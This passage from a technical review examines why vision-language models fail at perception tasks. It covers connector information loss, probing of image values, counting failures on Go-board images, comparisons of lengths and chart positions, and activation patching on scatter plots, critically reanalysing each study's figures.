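The evidence that the connector is at fault comes from measurements that aren't tied to any particular question. Li and colleagues tested LLaVA, Idefics2 and Qwen2.5-VL, in versions with 7 or 8 billion parameters. LLaVA's connector keeps all 576 patch vectors and lengthens each from 1,024 to 4,096 numbers. Idefics2's connector compresses 576 vectors into 64, and Qwen2.5-VL's merges groups of four neighbouring patches, which leaves 144.

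Their first measure is the overlap of nearest neighbours. For each image x in a collection, they find the k images with the most similar encoder features, N(x), and the k images with the most similar connector output, N′(x). They use pooled vectors. The overlap ratio is

R(x) = |N(x) ∩ N′(x)| / k

If two of an image's three nearest neighbours stay the same, R is 0.67. Averaged over all images, R is around 50% for LLaVA and Idefics2 on three collections of photographs, with a maximum of 61.6%. For Qwen2.5-VL it is only about 10%.

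The second measure tests whether the connector's work can be undone. For each VLM, Li and colleagues trained a separate network f to reconstruct the encoder's patch vectors **h**ᵢ from the connector's output C(**h**). The error for patch i is

Lᵢ = |**h**ᵢ − f(C(**h**))ᵢ|²

Where the error is high, f cannot recover the features of that part of the image. The table gives the average error on COCO, a set of everyday photographs, and results on photographs of birds. "Same species found" is the percentage of birds for which at least one of the five nearest neighbours belongs to the same species.

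| Model | Neighbour overlap, birds (%) | Same species found, before → after connector | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 40 | 21.8 → 17.2 | 0.087 |
| Idefics2 | 39 | 30.8 → 25.3 | 0.796 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 8 | 11.7 → 26.4 | 1.069 |

For LLaVA and Idefics2, a nearest-neighbour search finds the right species less often after the connector than before it. LLaVA's rate falls by about a fifth in relative terms. The study's text gives 41.4%, but that figure matches a different row of its results, for the single nearest neighbour under another measure of similarity. In Qwen2.5-VL, the connector changes almost all the neighbours, yet the rate of finding the right species more than doubles. Low overlap between the neighbours before and after the connector therefore shows that the connector has rearranged the images, but not whether the change helped or hurt. Li and colleagues note that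 "information loss", in their broad sense, could also be called a representational gap.

The reconstruction errors are hard to compare between models. Li and colleagues scaled the features using their mean and standard deviation, so a network that always predicted the mean would have an error of about 1 per feature. Qwen2.5-VL's error is 1.069 on all five sets of images, which suggests that f learned practically nothing. The connector can't have destroyed all the visual information, since the model can answer questions about images. The error also depends on the type of network used for f. For LLaVA, f was a simple network that handles each patch separately, and its error in one test was 0.050. When the team replaced it with a transformer, the type used for the other two VLMs, the error rose to 0.237, although the connector was the same. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate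 loss in the connector from a failure of f to learn.

### Reconstruction errors and wrong answers

Li and colleagues also compared images within each model, which avoids some of these problems. They scored captions with CIDEr, which measures agreement with human-written captions. LLaVA's captions scored 73.98 for the quarter of COCO images with the highest reconstruction error and 86.96 for the quarter with the lowest. Idefics2's captions scored 40.84 and 66.13 on the same two quarters. Qwen2.5-VL showed almost no difference.

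To study wrong answers, the researchers used VizWiz, a collection of photographs and questions from blind and low-vision people in which the part of each photograph containing the answer is marked. In LLaVA, accuracy was lower when the error was high in the marked patches and higher when the error was high elsewhere. In Idefics2, accuracy was lower when the error was high anywhere in the photograph. Qwen2.5-VL again showed no clear relation. In one example, LLaVA answered "18" to the question "What is the fifth number?" The correct digit was 8, and the patches containing it were among the ten with the highest error.

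LLaVA's pattern is the most interesting, because a photograph that is difficult in every way should have high errors both inside and outside the marked region. But the study's claim that high loss "reliably" predicts failures is too strong. For individual COCO captions, the rank correlation between error and quality is −0.077 in LLaVA and −0.214 in Idefics2, where −1 would mean that quality always falls as error rises. Small print or an unusual object could also be hard to reconstruct and hard to recognize for separate reasons. Showing that the connector caused the mistakes would require restoring the missing features and checking whether the answers improve.

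### How neighbours can change while a probe still succeeds

On the BlindTest images, a linear probe did as well after the connector as before it, even though a connector can replace half of an image's neighbours. These results can both be true because a probe needs only one direction in the feature space, while a neighbour comparison depends on all of them.

Suppose three images have two features each. The first is 1 if two circles overlap and 0 if they do not, and the second is brightness. Image A is (0, 0), B is (0, 2) and C is (1, 0), so A's nearest neighbour is C, at a distance of 1. If a connector multiplies the first feature by 10, C moves to a distance of 10 from A, while B stays at 2 and becomes the nearest neighbour. With k = 1, the neighbour overlap ratio for A is then zero. The connector has still kept all the information, since dividing the first feature by 10 restores the original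 values. A probe for overlapping circles can classify all three images correctly with its cutoff changed from 0.5 to 5.

The same holds for any connector that multiplies the features by a matrix W without discarding a direction. For every probe with weights **w** on the original features **h**, there is an equivalent probe on the new features **h**′ = W**h**, with weights

**w**′ = W(WᵀW)⁻¹**w**, so that **w**′·**h**′ = **w**·**h**

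The scores of the two probes are identical for every image. The squared distance between two images, however, changes from |**h**₁ − **h**₂|² to

(**h**₁ − **h**₂)ᵀ WᵀW (**h**₁ − **h**₂)

Unless W stretches all directions equally, some distances grow more than others and the neighbours can change. Real connectors are more complicated than a single matrix, so this proves only that changed neighbours don't imply lost information.

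A connector can also preserve the neighbours while losing the information needed for the answer. If the encoder marks overlapping circles only by a difference of 0.01 in one feature, a connector that deletes this feature leaves the neighbours almost unchanged, but no probe can recover the answer from the connector's output. Reconstruction error can miss this loss too. In LLaVA, where each patch has 1,024 scaled features, losing one completely would add only about 0.001 to the average error.

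How much the connector's output varies along a direction is also a poor guide to how much the language model relies on that direction. *Modality Collapse as Mismatched Decoding* (Billa, 2026) tested this in Qwen2-Audio, which connects a speech encoder to a language model much as vision-language models connect a vision encoder. Five directions contained 97.6% of the variation in the connector's output, and removing them improved the model's predictions, lowering its loss by 0.1%. Removing five other directions, with 1.8% of the variation, raised the loss by 1.0%. Distances between recordings in the connector's output would therefore mostly reflect directions that can be removed without hurting this model's predictions.

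### What the connector does lose

To tell whether a connector loses a particular fact, one has to test for that fact before and after the connector. Measured this way, the losses that Chandhok and colleagues found are small. In newer models, *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* reports a slight drop at the connector for counting in Ovis2.5 and InternVL3.5, followed by a recovery inside the language model. Since the image reaches the language model only through the connector in these two models, the counts must have passed through it in a form the probe could not detect. The study also found a strong drop at InternVL3.5's connector for the direction an object faces, but not in the other models, so this loss depends on the particular connector.

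Compression limits how much visual information a connector can preserve. Idefics2's connector reduces 663,552 numbers per image to 262,144, so it can't preserve every possible difference between images, whereas LLaVA's has room to keep everything. *Visual Representation Alignment for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) suggests, as a possible explanation for a training result, that features preserve less visual information after the connector than before it.

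### Image values in the language model

Inside the language model, later positions collect visual information through attention. In each layer, the model computes a query, a key and a value from the vector at each position. To update the position that will produce the answer, it compares that position's query **q** with the key **k**ᵢ of every position up to that point, and adds up the values **v**ᵢ:

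update = Σᵢ aᵢ**v**ᵢ, where aᵢ = exp(**q**·**k**ᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(**q**·**k**ⱼ/√d)

Here d is the length of a key. Each position contributes its value, and its key determines how much. The model stores the keys and values in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new word. Liu and colleagues use the term "image value tokens" for the values at the image positions. Later positions receive visual information only through these values.

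LLaVA-OneVision 7B has 28 layers with four sets of keys and values each, which makes 112 sets of image values. Liu and colleagues tested each set on six tasks. Four consist of marking out an object in a picture, and two of matching points or regions between pictures or video frames. Only the first task in the table involves a trained classifier, which gets five examples. Higher scores are better, with a maximum of 100:

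| Task | Connector output | Best image values | Original SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate object from background | 24.2 | 26.2 | 27.3 |
| Mark a shared object in several pictures | 58.4 | 61.6 | 62.0 |
| Mark an object from its class name | 51.1 | 54.6 | 59.1 |
| Mark an object from a description | 59.6 | 64.8 | 61.7 |
| Match parts of similar objects | 36.9 | 46.1 | 41.6 |
| Follow an object through a video | 57.4 | 65.8 | 59.8 |

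The best image values beat the connector's output on all six tasks. Picking the best of 112 sets gives them some advantage, but the gains of 8 to 9 points on matching seem too large for that to explain fully. The language model receives no information about the picture beyond the connector's output, so it must have made the existing visual information easier to read.

The last column is for the SigLIP encoder before the developers trained it as part of the VLM. It also beats the connector's output on every task, by 2 to 8 points. The connector could be losing information, but the developers had also changed the encoder, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects. In addition, the matching tasks rely on nearest neighbours, so stretching some directions could lower their scores without destroying any information.

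### Where the information rises and falls

The image values get better on average for marking out objects up to layers 14 and 15, then get steeply worse. For matching, they stay about as good as the connector's output at first, improve sharply in layers 7 to 10, and then decline. Liu and colleagues found a similar rise and fall for marking out objects in Qwen2.5-VL and in a version of LLaVA-NeXT.

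The decline in later layers need not cause wrong answers, because the text positions may already contain the necessary visual information by then. *How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) describes a similar change, in which information available only from the image peaks early and makes up about 6% of the predictive information at the point of decision. The paper interprets this as a translation of visual evidence into a language-like form. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) reports that only a small subset of vision-centred tasks benefits from processing the image vectors in the language model.

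Text placed before the image can also improve the image values, because the image positions can then attend to it. Liu and colleagues added a sentence giving the time of day and the type of road. For pictures of highways at night, a matching sentence raised the score for marking out objects from 63.4 to 68.2, while one describing a city street by day lowered it to 62.1. On other tasks, a helpful prefix added less than one point. But better image values don't guarantee better answers, since *Ask Twice, Look Twice* found that putting the question before the image lowered accuracy.

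### Keys that barely depend on the image

Some image keys are nearly the same whatever the picture shows. Liu and colleagues measured how much each set of keys in LLaVA-OneVision varied over 1,000 photographs and found two distinct groups, one of which hardly varied. That group includes all 16 sets in the first four layers. Such sets are rarer in the middle of the model, but they make up 14 of the 40 in the last ten layers.

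The team then stopped the text positions from attending to these keys, which also cut off the matching values. They measured the effect on POPE, a test of about 9,000 yes/no questions on whether an object is in a picture. The scores are F1, which combines how many of the "yes" answers are right with how many of the present objects the model finds:

| Keys blocked | LLaVA-OneVision 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B |
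|---|---|---|
| none | 78.1 | 87.9 |
| nearly constant, early layers | 65.1 | 69.1 |
| nearly constant, middle layers | 77.9 | 82.4 |
| nearly constant, late layers | 81.2 | 89.2 |

Blocking the early keys that barely depend on the image greatly reduces performance, so such keys can still be essential. Blocking the late ones improves performance slightly, but the gain depends on which late keys are blocked. As a control, the team blocked the same number of late keys that do vary with the image, and LLaVA-OneVision's score fell to 77.4. With a random selection of late keys, it was 78.6.

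Liu and colleagues conclude that the values of the late keys likely contain artefacts, or patterns unrelated to the picture, that make perception worse. The experiment shows that attending to these values lowers the score, but it doesn't show what they contain. Blocking them could also affect F1 by changing how readily the model says "yes". The team found gains on colour and position questions in another test, MME, but those are yes/no questions too. An improvement of 1 to 3 points is also too small to explain failures as large as those on BlindTest.

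### Right image values, wrong answers

Liu and colleagues also checked, question by question, whether the image values gave the right answer when the VLM did not. They computed answers by comparing the values directly, much as Fu and colleagues did with encoder features. The readout's overall accuracy follows from the percentages they report:

| Task (chance) | VLM right | Readout right | Readout right, VLM wrong | VLM right, readout wrong |
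|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching object parts (25) | 36.0 | 41.0 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Art style (50) | 53.8 | 81.1 | 33.3 | 6.0 |
| Visual similarity (50) | 79.3 | 91.1 | 18.5 | 6.7 |

On art style, the VLM is barely above chance, although a readout of the values that its later positions can attend to is 81.1% accurate. The readout is right and the VLM wrong on a third of the questions. Always using the readout's answer would raise accuracy by less than that, about 27 points, because the readout also fails on some questions that the VLM gets right. On visual similarity, the gain would be about 12 points.

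On matching object parts, better use of these image values would add only 5 points, which is within the margin of error for 200 questions. The readout itself is wrong more than half the time on this task, so most of the mistakes would remain, at least with this simple comparison.

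## Counting and comparing lengths: from visual quantity to a number word

In a matching task, the model only has to pick a letter, but in counting it must also turn a quantity into the right number. Chandhok and colleagues found that probes on encoder features count up to four objects better than the VLMs do. In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested up to 120 objects and attribute the counting failures to the step that turns quantity into a number.

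They divide counting into three stages. The model has to tell the objects apart, form some measure of how many there are, and map that quantity to a number. They call the third stage symbolic mapping.

### Stones on a Go board

Pang and colleagues first trained a small VLM from scratch, so they controlled every number it learned. Its task is to count the black stones in images of Go boards with 19 by 19 positions. The boards also hold white stones, up to 30 more or fewer than the black ones, so the total area of the stones does not reveal the count. Each stone fills exactly one patch.

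The team trained the language model to count how many times a given letter appears in a string, up to 99. It then trained the whole VLM to count up to 49 stones while continuing the letter training. The model had therefore learned to answer "75" for letters but never for stones.

The probe is a linear classifier that decides, for each patch vector **z**ᵢ, whether the patch contains a black stone. The researchers then add up the positive decisions:

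N = Σᵢ f(**z**ᵢ), where f is 1 for a black stone and 0 otherwise

They trained the probe only on boards with up to 49 black stones.

| Number of items | Model counts letters | Model counts stones | Probe's total for stones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–49 | 100% | 100% | correct |
| 50–99 | 100% | 0% | correct |
| 100–120 | collapses | about 0% | correct |

To check that the model uses the patches the probe identifies, the team blocked attention to between one and five stones. With up to three blocked, the model's answer almost always fell by exactly that number. With five blocked, it fell by five in only about three quarters of cases. This is good evidence that the model counts these patches, but the test covers only boards with up to 49 stones, which the model counts correctly anyway.

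A second experiment avoids number words. The model received a board and a string and had to answer whether the number of stones equalled the number of letters. The team again trained it on at most 49 stones. Accuracy stayed above 70% from 50 to 99 stones, though it began to decline halfway through that range, and it fell to chance above 99. The model can therefore compare some quantities that it can't name. The result shows precise comparison only if the unequal pairs were close in number, since a rough estimate is enough to tell 75 stones from 40 letters but not from 76.

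### What the wrong answers look like

When there are more than 49 stones, the model's wrong answers tend to be 49 or small numbers such as 5 and 6, and sometimes it gives no answer. Pang and colleagues infer that the model stops counting and gives memorised answers instead.

The small numbers may have a simpler explanation. The model writes numbers digit by digit, so 56 is "5" followed by "6". When it learned to count stones, every answer that began with "5" ended after that digit. So if the model correctly starts its answer for 56 stones with "5", it would probably stop there. If it answers "5" mostly for boards with 50 to 59 stones, the mapping is partly working.

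The team's explanation is that the model represents number separately in images and in text. As evidence, the team removed attention heads one by one to find which ones each task depends on. In 73.58% of cases, counting stones and counting letters had no such head in common. But according to the study's appendix, the language model has only two layers with two heads each. If each task depended on one of these four heads, picked at random, the two tasks would use different heads 75% of the time. The result would be stronger evidence if each task needed several heads, because random sets of heads would then overlap more often.

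### Counting in Qwen3-VL

Pang and colleagues repeated the tests with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, using boards of 6 by 6 positions with up to 20 black stones. They chose it because the other open-weight models they tried could not count stones reliably even when there were fewer than ten. Qwen3-VL's accuracy drops sharply above five stones and approaches zero at about 15. Its accuracy at counting letters in a string stays above 50%.

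The probe's total for the board is off by less than 0.1 stones on average. Probes on the language model's layers are more than 99% accurate through the first 40 layers and somewhat less accurate in the last 20 or so. When Qwen3-VL counts letters, it is often off by exactly one, while its answers for stones scatter widely around the right number.

These errors are harder to interpret because the prompt has the model write out a check before its answer, such as the number of stones in each row. A row has at most six stones, so a model that counts by row only has to name small numbers and add them in text, without having to recognise fifteen stones as "15". If its total is still wrong, it more likely missed some stones or assigned them to the wrong rows. That would be a failure to extract locations from the image vectors, a step that comes before symbolic mapping.

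### Where the adding happens

The probe in this study detects single stones, and the researchers add them up, whereas other probes read a count directly. A patch with a black stone looks much the same whether the board has 20 stones or 100, so the probe unsurprisingly still works on fuller boards. Its success shows that the encoder represents the stones separately, but not that any vector in the model contains the total.

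The same caution applies to the probes inside the language model, if they work the same way. A probe could detect the stones at the image positions in every layer even if the answer position never receives a correct total.

Other evidence suggests that VLMs do compute something like a running count. *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that single visual features encode an item's position in the count, and that researchers can extract this information and transfer it to another context.

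### How a right total can become a wrong number

This invented example shows how the probe and the model can give different counts for the same image. Suppose a 6-by-6 board has 11 black stones, and a graded version of the probe gives 0.98 at each black stone and 0.01 at the other 25 positions. The total is 11 × 0.98 + 25 × 0.01 = 11.03, which rounds to the correct count.

The language model has to collect the same information through attention, which computes a weighted average. If it attends equally to all 36 positions, a feature that marks black stones averages 11/36, or 0.306, when there are 11 stones and 0.333 when there are 12. On the board with 361 positions, one more stone changes the average by only 0.003.

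Suppose later layers multiply this average by 36, so that the answer position holds a graded quantity m = 11. The output layer now has to give every number n a score. Treating each number as a single word, one rule that works is

score(n) = n·m − n²/2

This score is linear in m, with a separate weight and constant for each number n. It equals m²/2 − (m − n)²/2, so the number closest to m always gets the highest score. For m = 11, "10", "11" and "12" score 60, 60.5 and 60, and "3" scores 28.5.

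The right number scores only half a point more than "12". If the output layer also adds one point to "12", perhaps because 12 is more common in text, "12" scores 61 and the model gives the wrong answer. The answer is still close because the graded quantity was correct. And if training on images never adjusted the weight and constant for "75", its score may not be the highest when there are 75 stones.

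But the model could also go wrong before the output layer. If it attends a little less to some of the stones, m might be 10.4. The scores of "10" and "11" are then 54 and 53.9, so the model answers "10" even though its output layer works correctly. The probe's total is still 11.03 because the probe adds up the stones outside the model, so it can't show whether the error is in the model's total or in its output layer.

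### Retraining the output layer

One way to separate the two is to train only the output layer, which just applies a weight to each feature of the finished vector at the answer position. If this training improves the answers, the vector must already have contained a more accurate count than the model gave.

In *[De|Re]constructing VLMs' Reasoning in Counting*, Alghisi, Roccabruna and colleagues (2025) tested seven VLMs on images of up to nine simple shapes, with the same number of images for each shape, colour and count. The models made many errors even when the images contained no other objects, and their accuracy depended on the shapes' colour and position. The team then trained probes on the layers of the best-performing types of model, including Qwen2-VL and InternVL3, and traced most errors to the output layer. Fine-tuning this layer alone raised accuracy by up to 21% and also improved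 accuracy on photographs.

This is more direct evidence for a mapping problem than the stone-by-stone probes provide. But an output layer trained on labelled counts is also a kind of linear probe, and like those probes, it has had extra training on its task that the original model did not get.

Some models also rarely give particular numbers as answers. Le, Irawan and Vo (2026), in *Counting to Four is still a Chore for VLMs*, asked ten open-weight models to count squares, triangles and circles. LLaVA-1.5 was never right when the answer was 7, 8, 9 or 11. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was never right at 11 but was right 20.1% of the time at 12. If the only problem were an imprecise estimate of quantity, accuracy should fall steadily as the count rises. Zero accuracy at 11 but not at 12 suggests a bias in which number the model outputs, like the Olympic-logo bias towards five.

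Le and colleagues suspected that the models pay too little attention to the image, which received only about 11% of it. They fine-tuned three models on counting, with a penalty whenever the image's share fell below 40%. On synthetic circles, the penalty raised Ovis2.5's accuracy from 84.9% to 85.2% and lowered InternVL3.5's from 63.1% to 53.7%. It raised Qwen3-VL's from 18.2% to 30.4%, but that model had scored 48.1% before any fine-tuning. Increasing attention to the image therefore did not reliably improve counting.

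### Comparing lengths and angles

A number word cannot be the problem when the answer is "Yes" or "No". Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Vision Language Models Struggle with Visual Arithmetic?*, study four questions of this kind: whether two angles are equal, whether two lines are perpendicular, whether two lines have the same length, and whether a dot on a line chart has a value between 60 and 70. They generated 12,000 images for each and used 10,000 to train a linear classifier on frozen features. The accuracies in per cent, where chance is 50:

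| Features | Angles | Perpendicular | Lengths | Chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 95.8 | 92.2 | 81.0 | 60.0 |
| SigLIP | 98.5 | 92.1 | 89.9 | 74.5 |
| DINOv2 | 96.2 | 94.7 | 81.8 | 57.3 |
| InternViT | 88.2 | 85.5 | 70.8 | 59.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 connector | 89.7 | 87.3 | 74.4 | 61.3 |

These probes do much worse on lengths and charts than the near-perfect probes for circles and line crossings. Either the features lack the information, or a linear classifier can't extract it. The second explanation is plausible for the chart because picking out a range from 60 to 70 takes two cutoffs and a linear classifier has only one, as in the earlier example of the offset between two circles. For lengths, suppose two features held the lengths of the two lines. A linear score for the equal pair (40, 40) is the average of the scores for the unequal pairs (30, 50) and (50, 30), so no cutoff can separate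 it from both. But the probes do well at comparing angles, which also involves equality, so the form of the question doesn't fully explain the poor results.

Huang and colleagues kept LLaVA-1.5's encoder frozen and fine-tuned its language model on the two hardest tasks. Accuracy rose from 50.0% to 95.4% on the length task and from 51.3% to 98.9% on the chart task, so the frozen features must contain enough information for both.

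After this training, the wording of the question made almost no difference. The model scored 95.2% on lengths with an empty question and 95.8% with an irrelevant sentence. It had evidently become a classifier for the one task it was trained on. Huang and colleagues conclude that the language model succeeds because it has more capacity than a linear layer.

This result rules out the encoder as the cause of the failure but reveals little about what the original language model was missing, because a network with billions of parameters is an extremely powerful probe and may have learned the whole comparison during training. The failure on lengths also differs from the one on the Go boards, where the small VLM could compare quantities that it could not name. LLaVA-1.5 could not compare lengths even though it only had to answer "Yes" or "No".

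### A training remedy and its gains

Fine-tuning a model on one task can harm its performance on others, so Huang and colleagues looked for a more general remedy. Their method, CogAlign, is inspired by the psychologist Jean Piaget's account of how children learn that a property such as length stays the same when an object's appearance changes. It uses 64,000 generated examples on eight topics, including length, angle, quantity and distance. Each example has an image, a question comparing two or more items, a right answer R⁺ and a wrong answer R⁻.

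The training method is direct preference optimisation, which uses both answers. It minimises

L = −log σ(β log[π(R⁺)/π₀(R⁺)] − β log[π(R⁻)/π₀(R⁻)])

Here π is the probability that the model being trained assigns to an answer, given the image and question. π₀ is the probability that a frozen copy of the original model assigns to the same answer. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from the original. The loss falls when the right answer becomes more likely relative to the wrong one.

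The table shows accuracy before and after CogAlign, in per cent:

| Model | Angles | Perpendicular | Lengths | Chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B | 51.8 → 79.8 | 50.5 → 51.5 | 52.5 → 53.4 | 50.7 → 53.2 |
| InternVL-2.5 1B | 51.8 → 52.1 | 49.6 → 50.7 | 52.3 → 52.6 | 60.0 → 66.9 |
| InternVL-2.5 4B | 60.6 → 72.3 | 54.9 → 56.4 | 56.3 → 60.0 | 84.0 → 86.3 |

All twelve scores rise, but eight of the gains are below 3 points, about the margin of error for a single score on 1,000 test images. Scores for comparing lengths hardly improve, although length is one of the eight training topics. Direct fine-tuning reached 95.4%, which suggests that the general method does not teach this comparison well, at least to these small models.

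Huang and colleagues also report average gains of 4.6% on CHOCOLATE, a test of whether captions match charts, and 2.9% on geometry questions from MATH-Vision. These are relative increases, equal to about 2.6 and 0.6 points, and LLaVA-OneVision's geometry score falls from 16.7 to 16.1. On average, CogAlign does about as well as the chart and geometry datasets it is compared with, or better, and uses 60% less training data.

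### High counts and touching shapes

The mapping account would be doubtful if probes on the encoder also failed at high counts. Pang and colleagues test this directly, and their probe succeeds at up to 120 stones in the small VLM and 20 in Qwen3-VL. But the stones in their images are easy to tell apart, because they never overlap and each fills exactly one patch in the small VLM and one image vector in Qwen3-VL. The team acknowledges that hidden or camouflaged objects could cause additional perception errors. Their results therefore don't show whether an encoder distinguishes the overlapping circles in BlindTest. Huang and colleagues don't test this either, since none of their four probing tasks involves counting.

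Models do have trouble counting touching shapes. In the tests by Le and colleagues, ten models averaged 39.1% on small, separate shapes of equal size and 53.0% on somewhat larger ones. On the 14 layouts with tightly packed shapes, they averaged between 10.9% and 28.2%. If the counts are comparable across layouts, the mapping from quantity to number can't explain this drop, because packed and separate shapes require the same number words. Le and colleagues suspect that the encoder fails to separate shapes when the gaps are small compared with its patches. They infer this from the models' answers, which could also be wrong because the language model merged neighbouring shapes that the encoder had kept apart.

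Their probe results are also evidence against the claim that the language model preserves the objects almost perfectly. The team trained small object detectors on features from three stages and scored how well the predicted boxes matched the real objects, with 1 as the maximum. The score fell from 0.705 after the connector to 0.372 in the language model for Qwen3-VL, and it fell from 0.554 to 0.282 for Qwen2.5-VL.

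The score partly measures how easily a detector can read the features, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean that information is gone. The detectors did better on the connector's output than on the encoder's, although the connector can't add information about the image. Drawing a box around a shape also takes more spatial detail than deciding whether a stone fills one image vector, which may be why the Go-board probes stayed above 99% through most of the language model.

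## Reading chart positions, surface slant and direction

The Go-board probes only had to detect whether a stone was there, but reading a chart also requires locating each point. Huang and colleagues used linear probes to test whether a dot on a chart had a value between 60 and 70, but these probes have only one cutoff and did poorly. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues, 2025) used a probe better suited to positions, and it made no errors.

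### Scatter plots with up to 16 points

The FUGU test has 768 scatter plots and 3,968 questions. Each plot has 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 points at whole-number positions on an 8-by-8 grid with labelled axes. No two points in a plot share both shape and colour, so a question can ask for the coordinates of "the red triangle". Other questions ask for the number of points, the distance between two of them, the point with the smallest or largest value, or the average position.

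Tartaglini and colleagues tested LLaVA-OneVision 7B, InternVL3 14B and Llama 3.2 11B. Llama 3.2 keeps image vectors out of the sequence that contains the question. Every fourth layer of its language model has an extra attention step, called cross-attention, through which the text positions take in image features directly.

InternVL3 averaged 69.3%, while Llama 3.2 and LLaVA-OneVision averaged about 55%. All three models always counted correctly when a plot had one point, but never when it had 16. Llama 3.2 and InternVL3 often listed the points' coordinates before answering, so the team checked the accuracy of these lists separately. Llama 3.2 got 91% of the coordinates right on the simplest plots and 20% on crowded ones. LLaVA-OneVision peaked at 60% and also fell to 20%, while InternVL3 stayed close to 100%.

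### Coordinates held out from training

The team trained 16 probes per layer, one for each combination of shape and colour. The probe for the red square, for example, has eight outputs for the square's x-coordinate and eight for its y-coordinate. Its input is the features of all the patches joined end to end, rather than their average. In Llama 3.2, which has 1,601 patches, this input is a vector of about 2 million numbers. With 16 outputs, the probe has almost 33 million weights, trained on 1,200 images.

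A probe of this size could memorise a great deal, so the choice of test images matters. During training, each x-coordinate appeared with only six of the eight possible y-coordinates. The 400 test images used the remaining 16 combinations.

The probes on the vision encoders scored 100% in all three models, although the red square had never appeared at the test positions during training. A probe that had learned a separate rule for every patch, such as "a red square in this patch means x = 3, y = 5", would have failed because it would have had no rule for the new patches. To succeed, a probe needs features that indicate x in the same way whatever y is. The encoders therefore represent the two coordinates separately enough for a linear rule to extend to new combinations. Randomly chosen test images would not have shown this, because nearly every position would have occurred in training.

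Researchers can measure a probe's baseline by shuffling the labels. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?*, one probe scored 0.99 on a scale where guessing should give 0.5, but the same procedure with shuffled labels scored 0.60. A score of 0.62 with the real labels would therefore not have been evidence of even weak success.

The chart probes were less accurate in the language model than in the vision encoder. Accuracy dropped sharply in LLaVA-OneVision and did not recover. In Llama 3.2, it rose gradually, with a jump after the first cross-attention layer, but never reached the encoder's level. In InternVL3, it stayed fairly high throughout. Tartaglini and colleagues infer that the main fault is in how information passes from the encoder to the language model.

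But the encoder probes read the image patches, while the language-model probes read the positions of the words in the prompt. The drop therefore shows that the coordinates did not fully reach the word positions, at least in a linearly readable form. They could still be at the image positions, where Fu and colleagues found that visual features survive through most of the language model.

### Swapping features between two plots

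To test whether the models use the encoded positions, Tartaglini and colleagues replaced some of a model's internal vectors with those computed from another image and checked whether the answer changed accordingly. This method is called activation patching.

Suppose the red triangle is at (2, 7) in the target plot and at (4, 5) in the source plot. The model processes both plots with the same question. At a chosen encoder layer, the researchers copy the source plot's vectors into the target run for the patches around both locations, to remove the triangle from (2, 7) and add it at (4, 5). The model then continues as usual. The swap succeeds if the answer changes from (2, 7) to (4, 5).

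Swapping the patches that contained the points always worked before the encoder's first attention step, as it must, because a swap at that stage amounts to editing the picture. In deeper layers, swapping only these patches worked less and less often, and swapping only the other patches worked no better than replacing the whole layer. The encoder had spread the information about each point to other patches, and the answer came to depend on both sets of patches.

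This may make the task harder for the language model, since it can't simply read the information from the patch where the triangle is. Tartaglini and colleagues note that the information stayed more local in InternVL3, the model that read coordinates best. But they compared only three models, which differ in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence that keeping the information local helps.

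### Giving the model the right coordinates

If misread coordinates cause the wrong answers, supplying correct coordinates should help. The researchers began each model's written reasoning with a correct list of all points and let the model complete the rest. Llama 3.2 and LLaVA-OneVision improved substantially on most questions. Starting from their own lists helped these two models much less or made their answers worse. InternVL3 changed little, as expected, since its own lists were nearly perfect.

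Correct coordinates did not help Llama 3.2 calculate distances, which requires squares and square roots, so part of that failure is arithmetic.

The result reversed on questions about the overall pattern of 16 to 128 points, such as whether the correlation is above 0.5 or which kind of curve fits. The correct list of coordinates lowered accuracy in every task, at every number of points. None of the models had listed coordinates for these questions on its own. They evidently got something useful from the picture that they could not compute from a long list of numbers, so the hand-off works for some of the information in a chart.

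### Fine-tuning on charts

Tartaglini and colleagues then fine-tuned all parameters of each model on up to 100,000 examples of both the basic questions and those about overall patterns. Average accuracy rose from 54.2% to 77.7% in Llama 3.2, from 59.4% to 77.9% in LLaVA-OneVision and from 67.1% to 85.9% in InternVL3. Because none of the models came close to 100%, the team suspects fundamental constraints in the architecture.

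The results by task make this doubtful. Accuracy before and after fine-tuning, in per cent:

| Model | Count | Position | Distance | Smallest or largest | Average position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 63.5 → 99.3 | 63.9 → 91.7 | 56.6 → 87.3 | 50.8 → 68.1 | 43.5 → 50.5 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 65.8 → 86.8 | 41.9 → 88.0 | 33.8 → 36.3 | 66.3 → 65.2 | 52.5 → 94.2 |
| InternVL3 | 63.9 → 100.0 | 91.5 → 99.2 | 69.7 → 87.7 | 80.5 → 88.5 | 22.0 → 93.3 |

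Training raised accuracy at reading a point's position, the skill that the probes tested, to between 88% and 99%, so it closes most of this gap without a new architecture. The remaining failures look specific to each task and model. LLaVA-OneVision learned to find the average of up to 16 points but not the distance between two, and Llama 3.2 did the opposite. All three models reached 98% to 99% on their training examples, so they could fit the tasks but did not fully generalise.

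This experiment can't show which component was at fault, because the training changed all of them. The best VLMs no longer typically have the untrained models' difficulty with positions. GPT-5 read 100% of the positions correctly and Gemini 2.5 Flash read 99.6%.

### Slant from polka dots

Unlike chart coordinates, which are whole numbers printed along an axis, angles in a picture are unlabeled. In *Anchored, Not Graded*, Zhang, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026) asked VLMs to estimate the slant of a surface from its texture alone.

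Each image shows two flat surfaces covered in polka dots and joined at a fold, like an open greeting card. The fold is either a ridge pointing towards the viewer (convex) or a valley (concave). There is no shading or outline, so the only cue is how the dots shrink and flatten. The images vary in optical slant σ, which corresponds directly to the change in the dots, and in field of view F, the angle that the picture spans. The physical slant, which the model has to report, is

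ρ = σ − s·F/4, where s is 1 for a ridge and −1 for a valley

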